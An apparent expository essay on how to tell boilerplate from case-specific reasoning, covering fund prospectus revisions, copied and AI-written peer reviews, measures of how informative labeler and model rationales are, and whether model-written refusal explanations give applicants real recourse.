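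Changing that language is hard because lawyers, compliance staff and independent directors all have to agree, and the SEC may question the new text. Tucker and colleagues argue that funds therefore revise a description mainly when it no longer fits, so readers can infer from a revision that something has happened. The 5% of funds that changed their strategy descriptions most in a given year also had the largest and most variable shifts in their holdings of shares, debt, cash and other assets, while funds with stable descriptions had stable portfolios.

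Under the definition used here, a fund's description is not boilerplate if it changes when the fund's strategy changes and otherwise stays the same. The argument depends on how reliably funds revise their descriptions. For example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 funds change their strategy in a year.

| How funds behave | Revised texts with a real change behind them | Unrevised texts that conceal a change |
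|---|---|---|
| They usually revise when they should, and rarely otherwise | 40 of 59 (68%) | 10 of 941 (1%) |
| Rewriting is cheap, so many revise for no reason | 40 of 325 (12%) | 10 of 675 (1.5%) |
| They avoid revising even when they should | 10 of 29 (34%) | 40 of 971 (4%) |

In the last row, 5% of all the funds changed their strategy, compared with 4% of those with unchanged texts, so a reader learns almost nothing from seeing an unchanged text. The prospectus study gives good evidence that large revisions accompany large changes, but less evidence about how often funds change strategy without revising the text. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the SEC should look for strategy descriptions that have not changed for five years or more, so they evidently expect some funds to change strategy without updating their descriptions.

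This argument doesn't apply to most individual decisions. An investor can compare a fund's prospectus with last year's, and it is useful to learn that nothing has changed. Adams, whose income was too low for the loan, receives one refusal letter and has no earlier one to compare it with. An inspector with all the bank's letters might learn from an unusual one that the officer had noticed something, but applicants who got the standard letter still wouldn't know why the bank refused them.

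Officials also have to be willing and able to depart from the standard text. In *Khosravi*, the visa officer used stock sentences despite the applicant's detailed plan for a hotel. The IRS was not allowed to change the substance of its dismissal letter, so the letter's standard wording was not evidence about any employee's work.

The argument applies better when an office reviews the same case repeatedly, as with a disability benefit that is reviewed every year. Even then, the standard text must give a real reason for the decision, the reader must have the earlier versions, and the writer must have some reason not to reword the text needlessly. Audits come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Someone who had both of EY's reports on Apple could ask why the later one no longer mentioned the European ruling. But auditors who are afraid of standing out will leave some passages unchanged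 when they should revise them, and a new audit firm may change the wording for reasons unrelated to the client.

A regulator can check for the first problem by comparing changes in the text with changes in the accounts. If the manufacturer in the earlier example halves its valuation of the rival it bought, but the auditor's passage about that valuation stays the same, the regulator has good reason to ask whether the passage ever depended on the facts.

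## How much copied and generic text is there in peer review?

Referees of scientific papers advise a journal or conference on whether the work is sound and tell its authors what to fix. An auditor may repeat last year's passage because the problem hasn't changed, but referees rarely have that excuse, because they are usually reviewing a new paper.

Complaints about empty referee reports often treat copying, genericness and machine authorship as one problem. A report is *copied* if its wording comes from a report on another paper, *generic* if its comments would suit many other papers, and *machine-written* if a language model composed it. A referee who types "the literature review needs more depth" afresh for every paper writes generic reports without copying anything. If a model turns an expert's precise notes into fluent prose, the report is machine-written but not generic.

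### Copied reports

An editor at SAGE, an academic publisher, noticed that two referees had left identical comments on two different papers. Day (2022), in *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud*, followed up by searching for duplicates among 218,204 comments on 66,815 articles at 19 SAGE journals. The comments came from 62,974 referee accounts, according to Day's conference abstract, *Searching for Misconduct and Paper Mills in Peer Review Comments* (a table in the earlier preprint has 62,794). Day found 357 accounts whose comments wholly or partly duplicated another account's. The abstract gives this as 0.05% of accounts, but 357 out of 62,974 is about 0.6%.

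Day tried six kinds of search. A search for exact duplicates took less than a second and found 29 accounts, while a search for similar comments took more than nine hours and found 204. Another search was for shared mistakes. Many referees write "This is an interesting paper", but two are very unlikely to write the same longer sentence with the same typing error. Each method found some accounts that the others missed.

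The most suspicious result was a cluster of 47 accounts that shared several reports and had reviewed 77 manuscripts. Editors had rejected some of those manuscripts because they suspected a *paper mill*, a business that sells authorship of fake research papers. Day assumes that the mill controlled all 47 accounts.

Much of the other duplication may be innocent. Referees share templates, quote one another and paste in headings from a journal's instructions. In the Retraction Watch interview *How to find evidence of paper mills using peer review comments*, Day guessed that fewer than one comment in a thousand was suspicious and said that such a search should only select cases for people to investigate.

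The 0.6% is a poor estimate of how common boilerplate is, because Day counted only text that different accounts shared. It would not include a referee who sent the same stock report to every journal. Day also left out comments that recommended rejection, and the searches would miss a mill that reworded its reports.

IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, checks referee reports for reused text. According to *New IOP Publishing tool detects duplicate peer reviews* (Holst, 2026), its detector has processed about half a million reports dating back to 2020. In nearly 2,500 of them, or about 0.5%, more than 60% of the text closely matched other reports. Some referees had reused a report for several manuscripts, and some of the matching reports were under different names. The company now runs the check on all the journals it owns. When its integrity staff confirm a duplicate, it discards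 the report and appoints new referees.

The two rates are similar but not directly comparable, because one is a share of accounts, the other is a share of reports, and the thresholds differ. Both suggest that wholesale copying is rare at these publishers. A referee who adds one stock paragraph to an otherwise original report would probably stay below IOP's 60% threshold.

### Review mills and recycled criticism

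Referees may also copy text to get their own work cited, not just to save time. María de los Ángeles Oviedo García, a professor of business management at the University of Seville, became suspicious of a published report that told authors to cite two articles the referee had co-written. She searched for the same sentence structure elsewhere. Chemistry World reported that she found 85 very similar reports at 23 journals published by MDPI, on articles that appeared between August 2022 and October 2023. Most of them pressed the authors to cite the referee's own work, and they shared typing errors. MDPI said it was conducting an inquiry.

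People now call such a network a *review mill*. In *Gaming the peer review system*, Oviedo-García, Aquarius and Bishop (2026) describe another in gynecological oncology, the treatment of cancers of the female reproductive system. They started from one report that combined stock comments with a request to cite particular articles, then used Google to find others with the same comments. This led them to 195 reports on 170 articles. In 186 of the reports, the referee suggested citing work by a member of the network, and 142 articles included the suggested citations. Five members of the network also held editorial positions.

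For comparison, Oviedo-García and colleagues examined 59 reports by other referees on the same articles and found that stock comments and citation requests were rare. This control is well chosen because it rules out the possibility that the articles shared a fault that any referee would have described in similar words. The study can't show how common review mills are, since the researchers found the network by searching for its wording.

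These reports also show that specific details can mislead. An article's identification number is very specific, but here it refers to the referee's work, not to anything in the manuscript. A program that counted names and numbers would rate the report higher because of its most self-serving sentence.

Other referees seem to copy criticism simply because it is available. Piniewski, Jarić and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging plagiarism in peer-review evaluation reports*, began with odd, vague reports on two of the lead author's manuscripts. In an online plagiarism check, five of the seven reports overlapped with other text by 44% to 100%. They then searched for sentences from one of these reports and found exact matches in 22 published sources. The referee had apparently assembled the report from several earlier ones.

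They then traced a three-sentence passage whose mistakes make it easy to recognize. It complains that "the debate or Argument is not clear stated in the introduction session". The passage, or a close variant, appeared in 50 reports at 19 journals. The papers under review came from quite different fields, so the reviewers can hardly have based these criticisms on the papers.

Only two of the 50 manuscripts dated from 2019, and 22 from 2022. Copying may have become more common, but journals also published more of their referee reports over this period, which made copying easier to detect and gave referees more text to copy. Comparisons between publishers have the same problem. MDPI and PLOS, another open-access publisher, account for 43 of the 50 reports, but both publish their reports while most journals keep them private. Piniewski and colleagues suspect that lower standards also contributed,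 but we can't tell from these numbers.

### How many reviews do models write?

A referee who wants to save time can now have a language model write the review instead of copying old text. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, so outsiders can check them for machine-written text. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) gives a widely used estimate for the 2026 conference. Emi works for Pangram, which sells software for detecting machine-written text. The company's detector, EditLens, classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully machine-written and found signs of AI use in more than half.

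As a check, Emi ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It labeled none of them fully machine-written, so it probably mistakes very few human-written reviews for machine text. But this check doesn't test how well the detector can tell a review written by a model from one written by a person and then polished by a model. That distinction matters because ICLR allows reviewers to use models if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result.

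Another detector draws the line very differently. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares the two on reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers:

| Classification | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully machine-written | 24% | 5% |
| Human, refined by a model | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

Nobody knows the true shares. Models were used in most of the reviews by all the detectors' estimates, but the estimates differ on how many reviews were written entirely by a model. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested Pangram's detector on reviews of known origin. The detector made no mistakes on purely human reviews but classified some polished ones as machine-written, so the 21% is better read as one detector's estimate than as a count.

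The trend is less controversial. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), which uses its own detector, reports that the machine-written share of ICLR reviews rose every year from 2022 to 2025.

A review written by a model may still contain a person's judgments. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a detector that has a model review the same paper and then measures how similar the suspect review is to the model's. With a threshold meant to flag one human review in 1,000, it caught 63.5% of reviews that GPT-4o had written by itself. They also had a model condense human reviews into bullet points and write new reviews from the points alone. The detector caught only 5.8% of those, and their content still came from people and could be as specific as the bullet points.

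### Are machine-written reviews more alike?

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, used Emi's labels to check whether machine-written reviews of different papers resemble one another more than other reviews do. They embedded all 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews and calculated the cosine similarity between reviews of different papers. The average was 0.486 for fully machine-written reviews and 0.467 for the rest.

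With so many reviews, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so its size is more informative. On average, pairs of machine-written reviews were more alike than pairs of the other reviews by 0.29 standard deviations. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random machine-written pair would be more alike than a random pair of the others only about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. When Baumann and colleagues kept only the weaknesses and questions, the difference rose slightly, to 0.35 standard deviations.

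The gap was much larger when they had two AI reviewing agents write new reviews for 60 of the papers. The average similarity across papers was 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude, compared with 0.470 for the conference's own reviews. GPT-5.1 used the phrase "if not, can you comment on" in its reviews of 13.3% of the papers, and Claude used "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7%. In the conference's reviews, no phrase of this kind appeared for even 1% of papers.

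The results likely differ in part because real reviewers use many models and prompts, and some add their own points, while the experimenters ran the same agents on every paper. Mislabeled reviews would also narrow the gap at the conference. Either way, an experiment with one model and one prompt probably overstates how similar machine-written reviews are in practice.

Even the agents' reviews depended somewhat on the paper. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, far higher than for reviews of different papers. Like Liang and colleagues' swap test, this result rules out only the worst case, in which a model writes the same review for every paper.

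### Generic criticism and borrowed criteria

Some researchers have read the reviews to find out what they have in common, which similarity scores don't show. Yu and colleagues compared 16 human reviews and 16 GPT-4o reviews of five papers submitted to ICLR in 2021. The human reviewers usually discussed particular sections, tables or results, and often named earlier work that the authors had missed. GPT-4o's reviews were more general and never cited specific related work. Most of them made very similar generic criticisms, which the human reviewers of the same papers had not made.

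Five papers are a small sample, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Yu and colleagues suspected that their prompt might have caused these faults, so they generated 6,000 more reviews with instructions to avoid them. Their detectors identified the new reviews just as easily, and they concluded that the gap between human and machine reviews doesn't depend on the prompt. But a detector can recognize a model's style even when the content has become more specific. To test whether the new reviews were still generic, they would have had to read them or match them to papers.

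Models can also fill a report with terms from their instructions. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) gave three models 58 journal articles from a department at the University of Sheffield and asked for scores under the criteria of Britain's national research assessment, whose top two grades are defined as "world-leading" and "internationally excellent". They then read the human report and three model reports for each of 15 articles.

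The models used these phrases often, usually with little explanation, and the human reports never did. One model wrote that a paper was internationally excellent in originality, significance and rigor but fell short of the highest standards. That sentence would fit every paper in the second-highest grade. It resembles the refusals the Canadian Supreme Court criticized in *Vavilov*, which repeat the statute and then state a conclusion. The human reports more often raised concrete problems or drew on knowledge of the field. For example, one judged that a study's results would be useful only where the study was done.

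Langfeldt and colleagues also found that 30 reports by the same model on the same article were nearly identical in meaning, with similarities above 0.9, and took this as a sign of standardized text. This is weak evidence of boilerplate, because a consistent reviewer's reports on the same article would also be similar. The relevant comparison is between reports on different articles.

A better sign is that the models' scores agreed with the department's ratings about as well when the models were given only the title and abstract as when they had the full text. One model's report based on an abstract included a request for more detail about the sample and the coding of the data. That request is a safe guess for almost any study of that kind, but it was wrong here because the article provided the detail.

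### Counting references to the paper

If generic reviews rarely refer to anything in the manuscript, a program can look for them by counting such references. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on this idea. Its program searches each review for mentions of figures, tables, sections, equations, theorems, page numbers and similar elements, and a language model judges whether the review engages with a specific equation or formal result. The model agreed with experts on 96.6% of a small test set.

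They applied both measures to 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. The table gives the results for their more detailed prompt. OpenReviewer is a small model trained specifically on peer review. The fourth column is the average number of references divided by the average length.

| Reviewer | Length (tokens, roughly words) | References per review | References per 1,000 tokens | Reviews engaging with the mathematics |
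|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 532 | 2.26 | 4.2 | 43% |
| OpenReviewer | 678 | 2.77 | 4.1 | 40% |
| Qwen | 1,120 | 4.96 | 4.4 | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 1,449 | 2.47 | 1.7 | 76% |
| DeepSeek | 637 | 0.84 | 1.3 | 29% |
| Gemma | 898 | 0.74 | 0.8 | 33% |

Three of the five models made more references per review than people did, partly because of review length. GPT-5's reviews were nearly three times as long as the human ones, so its references were much sparser. Qwen and OpenReviewer matched the human rate even after allowing for length.

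The reference count is only a rough guide to quality. Żurawicki and colleagues compared it with ratings from a model trained on human judgments of how useful reviews are. The correlation was 0.39 for machine-written reviews and 0.30 for human ones, all from 2025.

Reviews submitted by human reviewers have also become less specific on this measure. At ICLR, the average fell from 2.93 references in 2022 to 2.06 in 2025, and at NeurIPS from 2.06 to 1.77. Reviewers' growing use of models and heavier workloads may both have contributed, but the counts can't separate their effects.

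The prompt can greatly change how many references a review contains. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, tested the same version of GPT-5 on 50 papers from ICLR 2026. They told it to cite sections, figures and tables as evidence and had it write each part of the review separately. It averaged 113 references per review, more than 40 times its average in PRAIB, although their program looked for fewer kinds of reference. The papers also differed, but hardly enough to explain the gap. A high count may therefore show little more than that the prompt asked for references.

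### Fine-grained words and stock phrases

Fichtl and colleagues also scored the reviews with GranuScore (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026, *Granuscore*), which measures how general or specific their terms are. A program extracts the noun phrases and places each one in a space where general concepts lie near the center and specific ones farther out. A second model, trained on sets of answers to the same question at different levels of detail, combines the distance from the center with comparisons to 999 fixed reference terms. Scores run from 0 to 100, and more specific terms score lower. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82.

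To score a longer text, the program averages the scores within each sentence, drops the highest-scoring fifth of the sentences and averages the rest. In tests on pairs of terms at known levels, the method ordered 89% of pairs correctly when both terms described the same thing and 84% when they came from anywhere in the dataset.

Granularity is narrower than specificity as defined earlier. Ellinger and colleagues point out that adding that he set a new record to "The skateboarder won the competition" makes the sentence more specific, but doesn't make its terms finer. The score doesn't measure case-dependence either. A referee who told every author to test their method on ImageNet, a well-known image collection, would be using a fine-grained term in a stock comment.

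The next table compares the ICLR 2026 reviews on several measures. Fichtl and colleagues searched the weaknesses and suggestions for stock phrases that would suit almost any machine-learning paper, such as requests for a "more comprehensive analysis" or tests on "real-world datasets". The table gives the share of reviews that contained the most frequent phrase. The last column is the average rating out of 7 from GPT-5, which served as a *model judge*, a language model that grades text.

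| Reviewer | Length (words) | References to the paper | GranuScore (lower is finer) | Most frequent stock phrase | Model judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 454 | 1.3 | 68.4 | 7% or less | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 3,447 | 113 | 60.7 | 16% | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2,579 | 28 | 70.0 | 48% | 5.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1,893 | 0.4 | 70.1 | 74% | 3.5 |

GPT-5 used more specific terms than the human reviewers, both here and on 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. Its most frequent stock phrase was more common than any in the human reviews, but its reviews were more than seven times as long, which gave any phrase more chances to appear. Llama's reviews were generic on every measure, even though the prompt included the instruction "No boilerplate".

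This comparison calls for caution because the human reviews come from ICLR 2026, where Emi estimates that models wrote about a fifth of all reviews, and because GPT-5 graded its own work, which Fichtl and colleagues acknowledge may have favored it. GPT-5 gave all of its own ICLR reviews full marks for understanding, coverage, evidence and constructiveness, so we can't use those ratings to tell its better reviews from its worse ones.

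### References without judgment

Qwen's reviews show that references to a paper don't prove understanding. They referred to parts of the manuscript, such as figures and tables, about 20 times as often as the human reviews did, and the judge rated their understanding at 4.9 out of 5. Yet Qwen gave accepted papers an average score of 7.95 out of 10 and rejected papers 7.86, a gap of 0.09, compared with 1.53 for the human reviewers and 0.87 for GPT-5. Qwen's scores also had no significant correlation with the human reviewers' scores.

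Human verdicts are an imperfect standard, since reviewers often disagree and their scores feed into the decision to accept. A more direct check is whether a model notices the same problems as human reviewers. Fichtl and colleagues broke every review into separate concerns and had another model match each one to the concerns of the paper's human reviewers. They gave the matching model the paper and told it to accept a match only if both concerns made the same specific point. GPT-5 raised 52% of the human reviewers' concerns about the ICLR papers, while one human reviewer typically raised 27% of the others' concerns.

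GPT-5 raised a median of 36 concerns per review, against 11 for people, which gave it more chances of a match. When Fichtl and colleagues limited each review to the number of weaknesses that an average human reviewer raised for that paper, GPT-5 did about as well as a person. Over both venues, it caught 46% of the concerns that the analysis classed as essential to a paper's conclusions but only 12% of the minor ones, so its matches were not mainly minor concerns. Żurawicki and colleagues found that GPT-5 covered 93% of the weaknesses in human reviews from 2025, while DeepSeek covered 70%.

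These results are better evidence than GPT-5's 113 references that it responds to the particular paper. They still count some matches that happen by chance, because people make generic criticisms too, and a model that asks for more experiments in every review will often agree with a reviewer who wanted the same. Liang and colleagues tested for this with GPT-4 by swapping its concerns among papers and counting how many still matched, but neither of these studies did.

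## How informative are the reasons given by data labelers and language models?

Researchers pay people to label data for machine learning and sometimes ask them to explain each label in a sentence or two. Developers have used these explanations to train models to justify their own answers. Like visa officers, labelers work through many items quickly, but there is no applicant who could appeal if an explanation is empty.

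### Labelers who restated the question

CoS-E is a 2019 collection of explanations of the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, sorted 1,221 of them by whether they supplied background knowledge and whether they gave away the answer. They found that 88% supplied no knowledge. About half of those at least gave away the answer, like "discount shop retail shop" for a question whose answer was "discount store", and the rest did neither. For a question about why someone would like a large house, one labeler explained the correct answer, "lots of space", by writing "This word is most relevant", which would fit every question in the collection.

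ECQA, a 2021 collection, covers the same questions as CoS-E, but its makers gathered the explanations more carefully. Labelers had to say why the right option was right and why each wrong option was wrong. Sun and colleagues paid raters to compare the two collections on 120 questions, and the raters saw background knowledge in 86% of the ECQA explanations and 30% of the CoS-E ones. The raters were evidently more generous to CoS-E than the researchers had been, but the gap is still large.

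Sun and colleagues also wrote empty explanations by turning each question and its answer into a statement, such as "A human can find clothes at dress shop that aren't pants." Raters then chose which explanation they would give to someone who lacked the background knowledge. They preferred the ECQA explanation in 73% of cases and the empty one in 9%. For CoS-E, they chose the labeler's explanation in 3% of cases, the empty one in 5% and neither in 92%. ECQA's explanations were longer and covered more options, so the comparison can't show which of its requirements helped most.

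A third collection, e-SNLI, asks labelers to explain why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of these explanations fill in a template that goes with the label, such as "A implies B". For a premise about a dog running in the surf, the template gives "A dog running in the surf implies that a dog is at the beach." Because this repeats both sentences, it would do perfectly in a test where readers match explanations to sentence pairs, but like the mail-merge letter, it doesn't explain anything.

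### What an explanation adds

Chen and colleagues designed a measure, also called REV, that gives no credit for such repetition. They first generate an empty explanation, *b*, from the question and answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, *b* is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one model to predict the answer from *b* alone, and another to predict it from *b* together with the labeler's explanation, *r*. The score is the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to the answer *y*:

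REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

If the first model gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.4 and the second gives it 0.8, the explanation has doubled the probability, so it scores one bit. An explanation that only repeats *b* should score about zero, and one that points to a different answer should score below zero.

ECQA's explanations averaged 0.79, CoS-E's 0.24 and e-SNLI's 0.08. The most informative were QuaRTz's, which averaged 1.39 even though they mention nothing in the question. They are general rules, such as that the denser of two objects of the same size weighs more. This fits Schauer's point that a good reason is usually broader than the case it decides.

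*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) identified a flaw in the measure. The empty explanation contains the answer, and if a model can read it there, no explanation can add anything. This probably affects e-SNLI most, because it has only three labels and *b* comes close to stating which one applies. Even excellent explanations might have scored near zero there, so we can't conclude much about the labelers from the 0.08.

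Jiang and colleagues' alternative, RORA, takes the question alone as the starting point and tries to discount any words in the explanation that give away the answer:

1. Train a small, simple model to guess the answer from the explanation alone, and find the words it relies on most. A model this simple can't follow an argument, so these are likely to be words that leak the answer.
2. Have another model rewrite those words to suit each possible answer in turn, leaving the rest of the explanation alone.
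3. Train the final model on all the versions together, with a penalty that pushes it to ignore whatever differs between them.

The score is how much the explanation then raises the log-probability of the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues tested both measures on yes-or-no questions, including one about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. People supplied the facts that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. The two measures use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

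| Explanation | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts, plus a sentence stating the answer | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| The question and answer restated | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Only a sentence stating the answer | 0.147 | 0.038 |

REV gave its highest score to explanations that only stated the answer. RORA gave the facts a higher score, and adding the answer to them made almost no difference. Restricting a matching test to refusal letters similarly keeps the stated decision from affecting the result.

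On the everyday questions, ECQA's explanations had an average RORA score of 1.30. Those written by CoS-E's labelers averaged 0.40, only slightly higher than the 0.33 for mechanical restatements of the question and answer.

RORA is less reliable for single explanations. Jiang and colleagues had people rate how much new information model-written explanations contained, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with RORA's scores. That is much better than REV's 0.05, but too weak for deciding which labelers to pay.

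Neither measure depends on whether the explanation is true or the answer is correct. Chen and colleagues applied REV to reasoning that two early language models wrote before answering. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's reasoning had a slightly higher REV score, 0.99 against 0.92. Both models gave informative support for their answers, whether or not those answers were correct.

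### Model judges that only name the winner

Developers now also use language models as judges to do much of the labeling. These judges compare two answers, choose the better one and give a reason. Their equivalent of "This word is most relevant" is "Answer A is more accurate", which a judge could write whenever it chooses A.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested the rationales of seven judges. They built pairs of answers in which one contained a planted error: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or a missing qualification. When a judge chose the right answer, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the rationale. It failed any rationale that said only in general terms that one answer was better, or that blamed something other than the planted error.

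A model passed 622 of 700 rationales, 100 from each of seven judges. A person reviewed all 78 failures and 42 of the passes, and overruled ten failures and no passes. About 90% of the rationales therefore seem to have identified the real error. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the rest were generic and how many named the wrong error, so the rate of boilerplate could be from zero to about 10%. The reviewer could see the model's verdicts, which probably increased agreement.

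Pass rates varied more on a harder set of questions, from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures come from too few rationales to rank the models; the margin of error for Gemini runs from 11% to 78%.

The test also covers only correct verdicts, so it can make a weak judge look better than it is. In the harder set, GPT-4o-mini's rationales passed for 75% of its correct verdicts, but it was wrong so often that it gave a correct verdict with a sound rationale on only about 20% of the questions. All seven judges date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger models may do better.

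### Thorough legal reasoning and correct predictions

When an error has been planted, the checker knows what to look for. Legal reasoning is harder to grade because a response can go through every required step and still miss what decided the case.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to reason through each one and predict whether the court had found a violation. In its standard four-step test, the court considers whether the state interfered with expression and whether the interference was allowed by law, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students compared the model's treatment of each step with the court's and rated the model's comprehensiveness out of 5.

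One prompt gave the model no guidance on legal method, a second gave it an expert's description of the four steps, and a third had it work out the method from the court's official guide. The expert prompt raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.45 but didn't improve the predictions. The model was right in 18 of 22 cases without guidance and in 17 with either form of guidance. It would also have got 17 right by always answering "violation".

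Across 60 responses, comprehensiveness ratings were almost uncorrelated with whether the prediction was correct (r = 0.08, p = 0.55). The average rating was 4.27 for correct predictions and 4.20 for wrong ones.

This result is not conclusive. With 60 responses, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as about 0.3, and only about a dozen of the predictions were wrong. The students gave nearly everything a 4 or 5, and their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was just 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ratings this noisy would hide a modest relationship. Raina and colleagues also argue that a well-reasoned prediction can differ from the court's ruling for good reasons, such as ambiguity in the case.

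The close reading of individual responses is more revealing. In a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Türkiye, the model wrote that the evidence "strongly supports a finding that the interference was not lawful", then carried on to the later steps. That finding would have settled the case as a violation, so the model stated a conclusion without acting on it. It also missed that prison staff can't reasonably check large quantities of loose paper for hidden messages, the practical point that persuaded the court.

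The model's references did not reveal this weakness. It cited about 21 paragraphs of the facts per case, compared with the court's 13, and every paragraph number was real. But citing the facts often did not prove that the model had weighed the case properly, as with the peer reviews that cited dozens of figures and tables.

### When a true reason isn't enough

An explanation can also be correct, specific and faithful, and still fail the person who relies on it. Arunkumar V (2026) studied this in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, using settings where fixed rules determine the decision and a language model only writes the explanation. Because the rules are exact, a program can compute what the decision would have been if the applicant had changed something.

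In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars admission. Gemma-4-12B, a small model, explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the correct regulation, but didn't mention the home. If the family spends some of its savings and applies again, it will be refused again, this time because of the home.

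This explanation is not boilerplate, since it would have been different for a family with modest savings. But it doesn't let the person respond, which is one of the main purposes of giving reasons. It lacks what Arunkumar V calls *recourse validity*. An explanation has this property if changing some of the facts it cites, but not what the person is asking for, could reverse the decision.

There is a simple test for this. List every minimal set of facts that is enough for a refusal by itself, and call these sets R₁, R₂ and so on. Let C be the facts that the explanation cites and the applicant could change. The explanation gives recourse only if C shares at least one fact with every set:

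C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

For the family, R₁ is {assets} and R₂ is {home}. The model cited only assets, so C contains nothing from R₂ and the explanation fails. An explanation that cited both facts would pass.

One ground can be enough if the grounds overlap. Suppose a bank refuses people with low incomes or short credit records unless they have a guarantor. An applicant with both problems and no guarantor is refused on two grounds, R₁ = {income, guarantor} and R₂ = {record, guarantor}. A letter that gives only the first ground in full is still enough, because finding a guarantor would overcome both.

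Arunkumar V examined seven rule systems. Four control access to software, and the other three decide eligibility for food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of the seven, at least 95% of possible refusals with two or more grounds could not be reversed by resolving just one of them. Most possible refusals under the three benefit systems involved more than one ground, from 70% for food assistance to 96% for public housing. These percentages count every combination of facts once, however common it is among real applicants, so the percentages among actual refusals may differ.

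### How often models leave grounds out

Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models for 420 refused applications, half of which were refused on more than one ground. The standard prompt contained the rules, the application and the decision, with an instruction to write two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model extracted the facts cited in each explanation. On a sample of 200, the extracted facts led to the same verdict on recourse as a human reader's labels 95% of the time.

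For refusals with several grounds, the 11 smallest models gave recourse in 23% to 70% of cases, four mid-sized open models in 44% to 97%, and five frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 92% to 99%. Many of the explanations that failed stated a true ground in full, and 37% of all explanations that did so would have left the applicant refused.

In the housing cases, the small models almost always named a real ground, and 76% of their explanations named two or more. But only 20% gave recourse, because the applicants often had other problems that the explanations didn't mention. The next table shows how quickly performance fell as the number of grounds increased. The reasoning column covers four open models that wrote out their thinking before the explanation.

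| Separate grounds for refusal | Small models | Small models told to name every ground | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Those four open models gave recourse in 40% to 77% of all refusals with several grounds when reasoning was off or set low, and in 89% to 99% when it was on. With reasoning on, their explanations cited less than one more fact on average, so the improvement seems to come more from choosing better facts than from adding facts.

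The best systems often missed something in the hardest cases, which were refusals with four or more grounds. On these, more reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna's from 76% to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 76% to 78%. There were just 34 such refusals, so the figures are uncertain.

Access to the rules also mattered. Gemma-4-31B, the best of the open models, gave recourse in 97% of cases when it could read the rules and 58% when it saw only the application and the decision. In the housing cases, the rate fell from 100% to 15%. A company that has a chatbot explain decisions without showing it the rules will probably get plausible reasons that don't help applicants.

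### Asking whether the advice would work

Checking whether the stated reasons are true will not reveal this problem. Across all 20 models, when several grounds applied, explanations that named a real ground were no more likely to give recourse than explanations that didn't. Three model judges, asked whether the reasons were correct, rated at least 84% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings barely separated the useful explanations from the useless ones.

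The result changed when Arunkumar V asked the judges whether the application would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts the explanation named. GPT-6 Luna's ratings would rank a useful explanation above a useless one about 97% of the time, compared with 92% for Gemma-4-31B's and only 67% for Qwen3.8-27B's. The better question therefore helps only if the judge can work out the answer.

A similar change to the writer's instructions, telling models to name every rule that caused the refusal, improved all 14 open models that had room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points. However, most of the small models also cited more facts unrelated to the refusal. Asking what the person would need to change made almost no difference in the three small models that Arunkumar V tried it on. When a program worked out the grounds and put them in the prompt, the same three models gave recourse in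 95% of cases on average.

These figures overstate how often people would succeed by following the advice, because an explanation passes the test if any change to the facts it cites would work, even a change it doesn't recommend. Arunkumar V therefore had a program apply the changes that the three small models recommended when asked what to change. Their explanations passed the test in 25% to 34% of cases, but the advice worked in only 17% to 21%.

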